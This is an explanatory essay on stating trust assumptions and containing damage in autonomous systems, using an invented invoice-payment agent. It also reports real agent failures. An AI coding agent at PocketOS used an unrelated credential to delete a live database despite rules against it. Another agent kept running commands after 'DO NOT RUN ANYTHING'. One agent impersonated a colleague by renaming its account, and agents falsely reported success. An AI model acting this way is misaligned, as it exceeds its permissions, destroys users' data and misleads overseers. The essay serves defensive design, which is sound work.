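# Designing trust assumptions and damage containment into autonomous systems

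## Trust assumptions, faults and the path from error to damage

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include autopilots, trading programs and, more recently, agents built on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, including commands to other software. The builder of such a system can promise safe behaviour only under certain conditions, such as that the altimeter is accurate, the password has not leaked and the person watching the alarms is awake. A trust assumption is a statement about a component, a person or the environment that must be true for the system's guarantee to hold.

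Some of these assumptions will turn out to be false, so engineers write them down where they can be checked and build the system so that a false one causes only a bounded loss. The methods come from security, distributed systems, economics and dependable computing, which studies machines that keep working when parts break. These fields developed largely separately.

An invented company uses an agent to pay supplier invoices. The agent pays 200 invoices in an eight-hour day, averaging $1,500 each, for a total of $300,000 a day, or $37,500 an hour. For each invoice, the language model reads the document, matches it to an order, looks up the supplier's bank details and writes a payment request. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, builds the model's input, runs its tool calls (requests to other programs) and keeps its records. A bank moves the money. The company is the operator,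 which means it runs the agent and is responsible for it.

### Trusted and trustworthy

In engineering, a trusted component is one whose failure can break a guarantee the system makes, whether or not the component deserves trust. A trustworthy component is one that people have good reason to rely on. If one clerk can change suppliers' bank details alone, that clerk is trusted in the engineering sense, even if they take bribes.

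NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), a guide from the US standards agency, distinguishes trust, a belief that people can hold without grounds, from trustworthiness, which a component has demonstrated with evidence. The guide also warns that moving a system into a new environment may violate the assumptions behind an earlier judgement that it was trustworthy. For example, a year of correct payments to fifty domestic suppliers is weak evidence of how the invoice agent will handle foreign suppliers.

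*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines trust as "accepted dependence". One system depends on another to the extent that the other's failures would damage it, and the acceptance may be explicit, unthinking or, where there is no alternative, unwilling. The less a system can tolerate another's failures, the more it trusts that other system. The company's trust in its model can therefore be roughly measured by what the company would lose if the model went wrong and nothing else caught the error. The paper gives three remedies for a component that is not dependable enough: improve it, depend on it less, or add ways of tolerating its failures. An operator that rents its model from a developer can do little to improve the model, so most of its design work lies in reducing dependence and tolerating failures.

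*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents that use tools, lists the trusted parts of an agent system as the model's weights (its learned numbers) and standing instructions, the software that runs and isolates its tools, the store of passwords and keys, and the private document collections that the agent searches. But the survey also advises engineers to treat the model as an "untrusted code generator" and to validate its output before anything executes it. These positions are consistent because a corrupted model can do great harm, and there is little reason to rely on even an uncorrupted one.

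*Right to History* (2026) describes a system for recording what agents do, and it draws the trust boundary differently. The trusted part consists of the hardware and a small core program that keeps the log and checks limits. The agent can be left out entirely because the system guarantees only that the log faithfully records the agent's behaviour, good or bad. Guaranteeing that money reaches the right supplier would require either a model that reads bank details correctly or something else that catches its errors. Whether a component is trusted therefore depends on the guarantee, so a list of trusted components is of little use unless it states the guarantee they support.

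### One wrong account number

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish failures, errors and faults, which ordinary speech mixes up. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

Suppose a supplier writes on Monday to say it has changed banks. The letter contains the supplier's new account number and, in the footer, a sister company's. The model misreads the letter and copies the footer number into the supplier file. The misreading is the fault, and the wrong number in the file is the error. The error is latent because nothing has detected it, and there is no failure yet because no money has moved. On Tuesday an invoice arrives from the supplier. The harness fetches the stored number, and the model writes a well-formed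 payment request. The failure occurs when the bank carries out the request and sends $1,500 to the wrong company.

Because a fault is an "adjudged" cause, identifying it takes judgment. An investigator could place the fault in the misreading, in the confusing letter, or in the company's decision to let the agent edit the supplier file unsupervised. The record does not settle how far back to trace the cause, and the choice will affect who ends up paying.

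The chain also repeats wherever one part of the system relies on another. When the supplier file returns a wrong number, that failure is a fault for the payment step that relies on it. The payment step can then work perfectly and still send money to the wrong place. The missing payment then becomes a fault in the supplier's own finances.

Many errors never get that far. According to Avižienis and colleagues, the outcome depends on whether the system ever uses the bad state and on what redundancy it has, including redundancy nobody planned. A second letter from the supplier might prompt the agent to overwrite the number before the next invoice. Or the bank might reject the payment because the payee's name doesn't match the account holder's. If the company has been relying on that check without knowing it, it has made a trust assumption that it may discover only after switching to a bank that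 doesn't compare names.

The loss from the wrong account number equals the affected payments per day, times the average amount, times the days until someone stops them. If this supplier sends two invoices a day at the average amount of $1,500 and takes ten working days to notice that nobody is paying it, the loss is 2 × $1,500 × 10, or $30,000. An equally small error in a template that fills the account field for every supplier misdirects $300,000 in a single day. The loss depends far more on how many payments use the bad state, and for how long, than on the size of the mistake.

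A recorded run shows a similar chain in a real agent. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, retell the case of an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then waited 81 turns for a reply until the run ended. The harm came from how these steps connected, and none of them is a familiar kind of model mistake. Only two of the agent's 98 actions, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. In most of the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues traced, faults also entered early, well before the visible symptom.

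### Before, during and after the payment

Dependable computing has four means of dealing with faults. Prevention keeps faults out of the system. For example, the company could make suppliers enter bank details in a form with one labelled field. Removal finds and fixes faults, for example by testing the model on letters with two account numbers. Forecasting estimates how many faults remain and what damage they will do. Tolerance avoids failure even when a fault is present. Damage containment relies mostly on tolerance, since it assumes that something has already gone wrong.

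The best chance to act is before the payment, when someone can confirm the new account by phoning the supplier on a number the company already had. A check like this is called a gate if the action cannot take effect until the check passes. Bank details rarely change, so phoning about each change takes little time, but phoning about each of 200 daily invoices would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

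As the payment takes effect, the harness can hold the first transfer to any changed account for a day, or make sure the request reaching the bank is the one that passed the checks. Wang and colleagues warn about the gap between a check and the action that follows it. If a reviewer approves a payment at nine o'clock and the agent rewrites the request at ten, the approval doesn't cover the rewritten request.

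Once the money has been sent, the options are worse. The company can restore the supplier file to its earlier state, which is called rollback, but this doesn't bring the money back. For that it needs compensation, a new action that offsets the old one, such as a refund from the sister company. Compensation can also fail, for instance if the recipient has spent the money and refuses to return it.

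Wang and colleagues treat valid format, permission and reversibility as three independent guarantees. The request for the misdirected $1,500 payment, for example, was well formed, and the agent had authority to pay that supplier. A harness that checked both format and permission would have allowed the payment, but neither check determines whether the money can be recovered.

### What changes when the agent is a language model

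Companies automated payments long before language models, and much of that engineering still applies. Wang and colleagues identify three classical problems that take a new form with agents.

When a conventional program gets no answer from the bank, it retries by sending the same request again. The request carries an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the bank recognise the repeat and carry out the request only once. A language model writes the request anew, and the new version may differ. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that the usual advice for making calls safe to retry assumes the repeated call is identical. Even with the model's deliberate randomness turned off, rounding differences in the processors can change its text. If the model also invents the payment's reference number, the bank may see two legitimate payments where the company intended one. This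 can happen after a restart. The harness can avoid this particular problem by generating the reference itself and keeping it fixed across retries.

Stored information can be intact and still wrong. A conventional integrity check confirms only that nobody has altered a record since the program wrote it, so the wrong account number passes if the agent itself stored it. Ordinary databases also hold false facts, but an agent keeps writing notes in plain language and then reads them back as evidence. Wang and colleagues give the example of a summary that turns "not checked" into "verified", so that every later step relies on a check that never happened. They want each stored fact to keep its source, version and uncertainty, so that a later step can tell a confirmed account number from a copied one.

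External effects are changes in systems that the operator does not control. Restoring the agent to an earlier state does not reverse a payment it has made since then. The agent also cannot always tell whether an effect occurred. When a request to the bank times out, the bank may have paid, may be about to pay, or may never have received the request. Distributed-systems engineers have dealt with this ambiguity for decades, but according to Wang and colleagues, agent frameworks add to the problem because they often keep no record of which effects the agent has already initiated. The agent's own account is a poor substitute for such a record. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran nine recent models against simulated services with injected network faults, and the agent reported success in 90% of the episodes in which it had duplicated an effect.

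### Many steps, small chances of error

Agents also take many steps, and small chances of error add up. If a task needs N steps, and each is correct with probability p independently of the others, then

Pr(all steps correct) = p^N

At p = 0.99, the probability of an error-free run falls below one half at 69 steps. If the invoice agent takes five steps per invoice, or 1,000 a day, and gets each step right 99% of the time, about ten of its 200 daily invoices would contain an error, and only about one day in 23,000 would be error-free. For even odds of an error-free day, each step would have to be right about 99.93% of the time.

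Wang and colleagues call the formula only a baseline, because real steps are not independent and agents can recover. Dependence can move the result either way. If errors cluster, for example because one supplier's unusual layout causes mistakes on thirty invoices in a row, more days will be error-free than p^N predicts for the same average error rate. Earlier errors can also cause later ones. In one experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, researchers inserted wrong earlier outputs into a model's history, and its later accuracy fell. This doesn't change the chance of an error-free run, because it happens only after a first error, but it makes the runs that contain errors worse.

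Recovery matters more for containment, as a small model from the same paper illustrates. In the model, a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. For the invoice agent, "contaminated" could mean a wrong account number on file, and "failed" could mean money lost permanently. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run fails with probability 0.05 or returns to clean with probability r. After 100 steps, about a tenth of runs have avoided failure if r = 0, and about six tenths if r = 0.25. The error rate is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from better detection and repair. Wang and colleagues chose these parameters for illustration, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size.

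The formula also gives every step equal weight, but an operator should not. Of the invoice agent's 1,000 daily steps, 200 send money. An error in one of the other 800 causes no loss if it is caught before a payment goes out, so a designer with limited capacity for checking should use much of it on those 200 steps and the few records they all read.

### What a designer has to answer

Technical measures leave open who should act and who should bear the loss, and several firms usually have a hand in one agent. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of thirty experts who found that a single task may run through a model, a harness, tools and outside services that different parties maintain. They call for designs that state which decisions each party controls, what evidence would show its part in an incident, and when the duty to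 intervene or compensate passes to someone else. For the invoice agent, the designer's questions come to these:

- What does the company assume about the model, the supplier file, the bank and its own staff, and how would it learn that an assumption had become false?
- How much money can leave, and to how many accounts, before someone stops the agent?
- Which effects can the company undo, which can it only offset, and which are final?
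- What do the records contain, who could alter them, and what might be missing?
- Who decides, on what evidence, whether the agent, a supplier or an employee broke a rule?
- Who pays for the loss, and does that party have the means to pay and the power to prevent the next one?

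## Writing trust assumptions down and acting when one fails

To know what its invoice agent depends on, a company has to state each assumption precisely enough that someone could find it false. "The bank connection is secure" is too vague, because hardly anything short of a theft would contradict it. "Only the harness holds the key to the bank account" is better, because a single payment that the harness did not send would refute it.

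### Four ways to state an assumption

Security engineers often begin by listing the trusted computing base, which is the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. If the guarantee is that no payment leaves without passing the harness's checks, the base consists of the harness, the machine it runs on and the store that holds the bank key. The model stays outside the base as long as it cannot reach that key. Designers try to keep the base small because people can examine a short program more thoroughly than a long one. However, a list of parts does not specify what those parts must withstand.

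For deliberate attacks, a threat model fills that gap by stating what an attacker can and cannot do. Cryptographers write exact threat models. For example, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher in which both parties share one key. The attacker can ask the defender to encrypt any text under a fixed secret key and can see the result. This attack builds on an earlier one that needs 2^105 such texts, far more than anyone could collect, but the explicit assumption lets researchers compare attacks.

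For the invoice agent, the company might assume that an outsider can send any invoice or letter, including one written to manipulate the model, but cannot obtain the bank key or bribe a clerk. Every "cannot" in a threat model is a trust assumption. At a seminar recorded by Armknecht, Verbauwhede and colleagues, security specialists conceded that they often don't assume the worst, despite their field's reputation for doing so.

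A fault model describes how parts break without an attack. Kopetz (2004) requires it to specify the ways a part can fail and how often each occurs. Failures range in severity from crashes, in which a part stops and does nothing more, to arbitrary faults, in which it can produce any output, including a wrong answer that looks right. A model that copies the wrong account number into a well-formed request has an arbitrary fault, and a harness that watches only for crashes and timeouts will let the request through.

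An assume-guarantee contract has the form "if A holds, G holds". This form is useful because one component's guarantee can serve as another's assumption. For example, the payment step guarantees that money reaches the right supplier if the supplier file holds the right account number, and the file holds the right number if a clerk confirmed every change by phone. The chain ends at an assumption that nobody guarantees, such as that the phone number belongs to the supplier. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) extends the method to probabilities, so engineers can work out a system's reliability component by component.

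Contracts also show when a mathematical proof applies to a real machine. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) separates an abstract guarantee, which engineers prove about a model of the system, from an operational guarantee about the system itself. The assumption connects the two, so if it fails, the proof is still correct but no longer applies to the machine. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system core whose developers proved substantial guarantees and documented the assumptions behind them.

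It must also be possible for all the assumptions to be true at once, as *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) points out. Suppose the company's safety argument assumes that its one reviewer confirms all 200 daily payments by phone, that each call takes ten minutes, and that the reviewer works eight hours a day. The calls alone would take 33 hours, so the three assumptions can't all be true. A conclusion drawn from them may be logically valid, but it can't apply to any real company.

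### What a proof is worth if its assumption may fail

In 1992 David Powell, a dependability researcher at the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, gave a name to the probability that an assumption holds in the real system: assumption coverage. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, expresses its effect in one line. With A for the assumption and G for the guarantee,

Pr(G) = Pr(G | A) × Pr(A) + ε

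Here ε is the probability that the assumption fails and the guarantee holds anyway, through luck or some unplanned safeguard. A perfect proof of "if A, then G" makes the first factor equal to 1 but gives no information about ε, so the proof can support a probability of at most Pr(A) for the guarantee. If a proof about the invoice agent rests on five independent assumptions, each with a 99% chance of holding, it supports a probability of 0.99^5, or about 95%. Better evidence for the weakest assumption might raise that figure, but more work on the proof will not.

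A coverage figure also needs to specify the period it applies to. An assumption with a 99.9% chance of holding on any one day, independently of other days, has only a 78% chance of holding every day of a 250-day working year.

An engineer can raise coverage by assuming less, though this usually costs more. In Powell's example, each machine fails on average once in five years and the machines must work together for ten hours, so a single machine fails in about one run in 4,400. A pair of machines can survive the loss of one if machines fail only by crashing. If 99% of faults are crashes, the pair fails in about one run in 217,000. Four machines, arranged to tolerate one fault of any kind, fail in about one run in 3.2 million. If more than about 99.94% of faults are crashes, the pair fails less often than the four because it has fewer machines that can break. If fewer than half are crashes,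 the pair fails more often than a single machine.

A language model is far below 99.94% on that scale because many of its faults produce plausible output, such as the false reports of success in Li's experiment. A design that assumes the model will fail visibly has low coverage, however carefully the engineers build the rest.

Attackers make coverage harder to estimate. If the bank's name check is out of service on 1% of days, its coverage is 99% against random mistakes but close to zero against a thief who knows which days those are.

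Some assumptions can be monitored while the system runs. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) recommends splitting a complex assumption into parts that existing monitors can observe. It also favours assumptions whose failure usually means real danger, because operators learn to ignore alarms that are often false. According to *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, it may be possible to monitor response times, permissions and sensor errors, but perhaps not human motives. When an assumption can't be monitored, the designer needs outside evidence, a cautious limit or a weaker guarantee. For example, a company cannot observe whether a clerk is honest, but it can limit how much money one clerk's approval releases.

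### How much trust to place in the model

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue for placing as little trust as possible in AI components. Their argument starts from the limits of testing. When a harm must be very rare, say once in a million demands, engineers have traditionally combined tests with a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Nobody understands a trained model that well. Developers produce its behaviour by experimenting on a limited set of examples.

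Testing alone can establish little, as the invoice agent shows. To show with 95% confidence that the agent's error rate is below one in a million, the company would need about three million consecutive payments without an error. At 50,000 payments a year, that would take 60 years, and the supplier mix and the model would have to stay the same throughout.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore put simpler components around the model to guard it, with conventionally engineered ones at the outermost layer. This design can justify strong claims about the whole system while assuming little about the AI. They call this the dependability perspective. The alternative, the trustworthiness perspective, is to try to justify confidence in the model itself through training, testing and internal safeguards. They see a spectrum between the two, partly because some guards need AI for perception. A guard on a self-driving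 car, for example, has to locate the other cars. For the invoice agent, ordinary software can compare amounts and account numbers, but someone or something still has to judge whether a letter really came from the supplier.

Guards also need a clear definition of what counts as wrong, and they may miss failures in which every component meets its specification. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute many serious accidents to unexpected interactions between such components, often because designers had drawn the system's boundary too narrowly.

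In *Active Trust Management for Autonomous Adaptive Survivable Systems (ATM's for AAss's)*, Shrobe and Doyle (2001) propose that systems treat every machine as suspect to some degree, keep revising that judgement from evidence, and use it to choose where to run each task. They reject the traditional assumption of a trusted computing base (TCB) that nobody can corrupt: "Unfortunately, we don't have TCB's, and experience suggests that we never will."

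They illustrate this with a fictional system that must decide where to move critical work after a computer named Grant crashes. The best available machine, Harding, has been behaving oddly since a series of password scans. In one version of the story, intruders have guessed an ordinary user's password and are using Harding to share pirated software. Moving the work there is reasonable, because the intruders cannot interfere with the work and the other machines are busier. In another version, the system protects an embassy during a period of international tension, and the intruders may have full control of Harding, so a slower machine is the better choice. How far to trust a machine therefore depends on whether someone has broken into it, who that probably is, and what the machine will be used for.

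With this approach, the software that estimates trust becomes an attractive target, because whoever controls it can send work to a machine they choose. The system still depends on a core, even if nobody assumes that core is incorruptible. The company can draw on both papers by keeping its payment checks small and conventional, and by agreeing with the bank on a daily limit that still applies if someone takes over the machine running those checks.

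### A contract that withdraws permission

Once someone notices that an assumption has failed, the agent's authority should change. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, observe that a threat model can identify the risk that an agent will misuse a tool, but the running software must still allow or refuse each particular call. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes a Runtime Assurance Contract for making that decision from current evidence. It has six parts, which for the invoice agent might look like this:

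- An autonomy boundary, which allows an action, denies it or requires review. The company might allow payments under $5,000 to confirmed accounts and require review above that.
- Component eligibility, which settles whether a particular model or tool may do this task. A new model version might be eligible to read invoices but not to prepare payments.
- A transition policy, which selects the next step: run a component, verify, retry, switch to another component, escalate to a person, wait in a safe state, act or stop.
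- Human authority and capacity, which names the responsible reviewer, the deadline for an answer and the longest acceptable queue.
- An evidence schema, which fixes what the harness records at every step, including the versions of the rules, the model and the input.
- Hard gates, the mandatory checks.

The agent may act only if the transition policy has selected "act" and every applicable gate has returned a pass:

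Permit = [next step is "act"] AND [gate 1 passes] AND … AND [gate n passes]

A gate can return pass, fail or unknown, and unknown has the same effect as fail. If the harness treated a timed-out name check as a pass, anyone who could overload the name-check service could switch off the protection, and an ordinary outage would do the same by accident. Declaring a gate irrelevant would also bypass it, so the contract permits this only if the current policy records the reason.

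A refusal does not have to end the task. In Zabolotnii's example, an agent prepares a medication order from an outdated list. The order fails the context gate, so the agent refreshes the list and tries again. A clinician must then approve the order within a set time, and if no clinician is available, the order waits or stops. An approval applies only to the versions the clinician saw. This closes the gap between check and action that Wang and colleagues warned about.

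Blocking on every unknown delays payments to suppliers, and an attacker who cannot steal from the company may still be able to halt its payments. Zabolotnii acknowledges the danger of delayed or denied service but did not measure it in a working deployment.

### Gates compared with a weighted score

A common alternative is to add up risk signals. Each signal m has a weight w, and the system allows the action if the sum of w × m stays below a threshold τ. Good results on some signals can therefore offset a bad result on another. Zabolotnii found an introductory example in a vendor's documentation that uses weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6. A message judged 85% likely to be a request for someone's password scores 0.45 × 0.85, or about 0.38, and is allowed if nothing else looks suspicious.

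Suppose the company gave those weights to three yes-or-no signals: a recently changed account, an unusual amount and a new supplier. A changed account would score 0.45 by itself, so the harness would pay. A mandatory gate on changed accounts would stop the payment.

Zabolotnii built 174 cases to compare the rules. In each, a coding agent proposes to write a file. Half contained a planted fault, such as a hidden password or a path that appears to stay in the permitted folder but leads outside it. The other half were harmless counterparts. (An earlier version reported 280 cases, but most were near-copies, so Zabolotnii rebuilt the set.) At the vendor's weights and threshold, the score admitted 56 of the 63 faults that called for a block and all 24 that called for human review. The gates admitted none of the 63 but at first missed seven of the 24 review cases. They caught all 24 only after Zabolotnii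 changed the checks in response to those misses.

The score's poor result came from its settings. With the best weights and threshold chosen in hindsight, it matched the gates on every case, including two harmless ones that both refused. Zabolotnii proves that, for yes-or-no signals, the two rules agree exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, provided that both rules read the same signals and each signal appears alone in some case. Any single warning is then enough to refuse, whatever the other signals show. If the threshold is higher than a signal's weight, a case that triggers only that signal passes the score but fails the gates. The practical advantage of gates is that nobody can undo them by adjusting a weight.

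A harder test used 124 cases written by OpenAI's Codex, which was given the policy and a description of the gates but not the code. The gates and the tuned score admitted the same 35 of the 79 planted faults. Zabolotnii then reviewed each one and excluded those caused by the test software, those involving obviously fake passwords, and those outside the checks' stated scope. That left 16 admitted faults out of 62, about a quarter. Seven were passwords in places the scanner did not recognise, such as inside a web address, and eight were ways of silencing a project's tests.

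No rule for combining signals could have caught them, because a decision rule works only from what the detectors report. If a faulty action and a harmless one produce identical reports, the rule must allow both or refuse both. In the invoice example, if no check compares the account number with an independent source, a payment to the sister company produces the same reports as a correct one. The company needs another check there, and adjusting the thresholds on its existing ones won't help.

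Zabolotnii also tested the contract's records of versions and approvals. The full contract gave the intended result in all 18 hand-written sequences, while gates that checked only the current state did so in 12. But in a later trial with 72 attempted actions, another program that kept the same records and enforced the same policy did equally well. The evidence therefore favours keeping those records more than this particular design. All the cases were synthetic.

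### How assumptions expire

An assumption that was reasonable when it was written down may need replacing later, sometimes because the system has changed. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) defines a reliability certificate as a lower limit on reliability, a set of assumptions and a scope, which includes the mix of tasks and the model versions. A certificate for one version does not carry over to the next, so if the developer upgrades the invoice agent's model, the earlier test results no longer count.

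In other cases the system stays the same, but people learn something new about it. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message and that nobody altered it. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years as a candidate for a US standard. Its security depended on the difficulty of a mathematical problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points. Researchers knew that an attacker who found a certain hidden symmetry in the grid could attack the scheme, but they did not know whether anyone could find one.

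In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had done so in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack halved HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, the estimated work needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, but doubling the keys to restore the intended security would have removed much of HAWK's appeal. The designers withdrew it about 17 hours after the public disclosure, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack harmed no users.

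On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had discovered flaws in some of the methods that secure internet traffic. A US government announcement had referred to new discoveries three days earlier. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and "have always existed", so the assumption that these methods were sound was always false. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms, so outside operators cannot check whether their own systems are affected. Both companies are moving their systems to the newer US post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

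Those standards rest on assumptions too. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that separate research had left Anthropic "somewhat less confident" over the long term in the mathematics behind two of them. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a group of cryptographers, found that the new attack needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks on these standards, and even those earlier attacks are impractical. The group still recommends switching to the standards. It also encourages combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and building systems in which operators can replace a scheme quickly. The US National Security Agency told operators of sensitive systems to inventory their algorithms, and Otto notes that it emphasized how easily algorithms can be replaced as well as how strong they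 are. A company that knows where it uses each algorithm and has rehearsed replacing one can respond to the next discovery even if it didn't predict it.

### The invoice agent's assumptions

The company should agree on the responses in the last column below in advance, because whoever discovers a failed assumption may have only minutes to act before the next payment.

| Assumption | What depends on it | How the company checks it | What happens if it fails |
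|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier file holds the right account number | Every payment to that supplier | A clerk phones a previously known number after each change | The harness holds that supplier's payments, and staff trace earlier ones |
| The bank rejects payments when the name and account do not match | The last chance to catch a wrong number | Staff send a small monthly test payment with a wrong name to the company's own second account | Staff confirm by phone the first payment to every account |
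| Only the harness can use the bank key | The guarantee that every payment passes the gates | Software compares the bank's list of payments with the harness's list every hour | The bank cancels the key and all payments stop |
| The model is the version that the company tested | The estimated error rate | The harness reads the version on every call | The model only drafts payments, and a person approves each one, until it passes the tests again |
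| A reviewer can answer within the deadline | Payments over $5,000 and payments to changed accounts | The harness tracks the queue and response times | Payments wait, and none goes through by default |
| The clerk who confirms account changes is honest | The accuracy of the supplier file | A colleague repeats a random sample of the calls, which gives only partial evidence | The company suspends the clerk's access and rechecks every change they approved |
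| The signature and encryption methods are sound | The bank connection and signed approvals | No direct test exists, so staff keep an inventory and follow official warnings | The company switches to a replacement it has already rehearsed, and pays through the bank's branch until the switch is complete |

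## Limiting what an agent can reach and spend

A company may not learn that an assumption was false until a supplier complains. Limits on the agent's authority reduce the loss in the meantime, even if nobody wrote the assumption down.

In a 1975 survey of computer protection, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out two principles for such limits. Least privilege means that a program gets only the permissions its job requires. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. The invoice agent has to read invoices, look up suppliers and request payments, so under least privilege it gets permission to do those things but not to change salaries. Under complete mediation, the system checks a retry or a payment marked "urgent" the same way it checks any other request.

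### Permissions that shrink when passed on

Most systems grant access by identity, so a program logs in as someone and the system looks up what that person may do. A capability is instead an unforgeable token that names an object and the operations its holder may perform on it. A program without the token cannot perform those operations, whoever it is working for. A holder can pass on a weaker version of the token but not a stronger one.

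*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a test of capabilities on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the emails, files and web pages the agent reads (prompt injection). The model was given the same list of functions in two set-ups. In the first, seL4 gave the model's compartment capabilities for every function, and in the second, only for those the task needed. Attacks succeeded less often in the second set-up, and since the prompts were identical, the missing capabilities account for the difference.

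Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, writes the narrowing as a formula. A scope S consists of permitted resources R, permitted types of action A, permitted classes of data D, and forbidden combinations of actions X. When one agent delegates to another, the new scope is

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

When an agent delegates to a sub-agent, the sub-agent has only the permissions that both agents' scopes include, and it must follow the prohibitions in either scope. For example, if an invoice agent may read invoices and make payments, and it delegates to a sub-agent whose role is to read invoices and search the web, the sub-agent can only read invoices.

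The forbidden combinations cover actions that are harmless alone. Editing an account number and making a payment are both routine, but together they can redirect money, so the company could forbid an agent to do both in one session. Muruaga's rule doesn't apply across sessions, however, so it wouldn't stop an agent from misreading an account number on Monday and paying the wrong account on Tuesday.

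An agent can pass on only the budget it has left, so one that has used $30,000 of a $50,000 allowance can give its sub-agents at most $20,000. The company also needs one shared counter for the sub-agents' total spending, because three sub-agents with separate $20,000 allowances could spend $60,000 between them.

Muruaga tested the scheme by assuming that the attacker already controlled the model and inserting the attacker's call right after the first legitimate one. Attempts to send out private data succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the scheme, depending on the type of task, and in none with it. The scheme doesn't inspect the details of each call, so it can't distinguish a payment to the wrong account from a payment to the right one. It also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed by 8.6 percentage points in one configuration and 13.9 in another.

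### The PocketOS deletion

An agent that holds its user's full credentials defeats both of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles. It can do everything the user can, whatever the task. The system still checks each request, but only for whether the user has permission, so it allows any mistaken request that the user would be permitted to make. The agent that Wang and colleagues describe could rename its own account, which its task didn't call for, because it had an administrator's login.

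PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, had this problem on April 24, 2026, as its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a key, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single request that deleted the volume, which held the live database, in nine seconds.

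Crane had created the key for adding and removing web domains. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that it was a long-lived token with access to the whole account, the broadest kind Railway issues. Crane complained that Railway offered nothing narrower. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. The agent also bypassed Railway's tool server for AI agents and called an older interface directly. That interface deleted volumes immediately, although Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion.

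Railway kept the backups in the same volume, so Crane believed they were gone too and restored a three-month-old copy. PocketOS's customers spent Saturday serving renters whose bookings they couldn't see. According to Abdelwahab, the backups had only looked unavailable, and Railway recovered all the data. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive told ABC News the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch. PocketOS was therefore without its data for about two days, not permanently as the first reports suggested.

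PocketOS had assumed that a key made for domains could only change domains. A project token might not have prevented the deletion, because Abdelwahab describes these tokens as limited by project and environment. Unless they also limit the type of operation, a token for the live system's domains could still delete the live system's data. A sandbox is an enclosed environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach. One that contained only staging files and staging keys would have prevented the deletion, because the agent would have found no key to the live database.

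The agent had written instructions to avoid destructive commands in both Cursor's standing prompt and PocketOS's project rules, but it ran one anyway. Crane publishes what he calls the agent's written confession, which lists the rules the agent broke and attributes the deletion to a guess that it would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what caused its action, but the instructions failed whatever the cause.

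Crane also recounts an earlier case, which a member of Cursor's team acknowledged in December 2025. A user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the message but kept running commands, deleting files and shutting down programs. Cursor attributed this to a bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent read-only until the user approves a plan. The user had assumed that the tool would enforce its own restriction. Read-only operating system file permissions would have protected the files despite the bug.

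### Keys that expire

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises against giving agents long-lived or shared credentials. The harness should instead exchange a task's authorisation for a short-lived key that permits one kind of action on one resource, and keep that key out of the text the model reads. The guide also warns that a harness alone does not isolate an agent, since isolation depends on the machine and the controls around it.

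Stopping an agent and cancelling its keys are separate jobs. If the company shuts down the invoice agent but leaves its bank key valid, any other program with a copy of the key can still make payments. If it cancels the key but leaves the agent running, the agent may keep using any other systems it can reach.

A key that expires after 15 minutes limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy. At the agent's normal pace, the company pays out $9,375 in that time, but a thief may spend faster, so the system also needs a spending limit.

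### The Rule of Two

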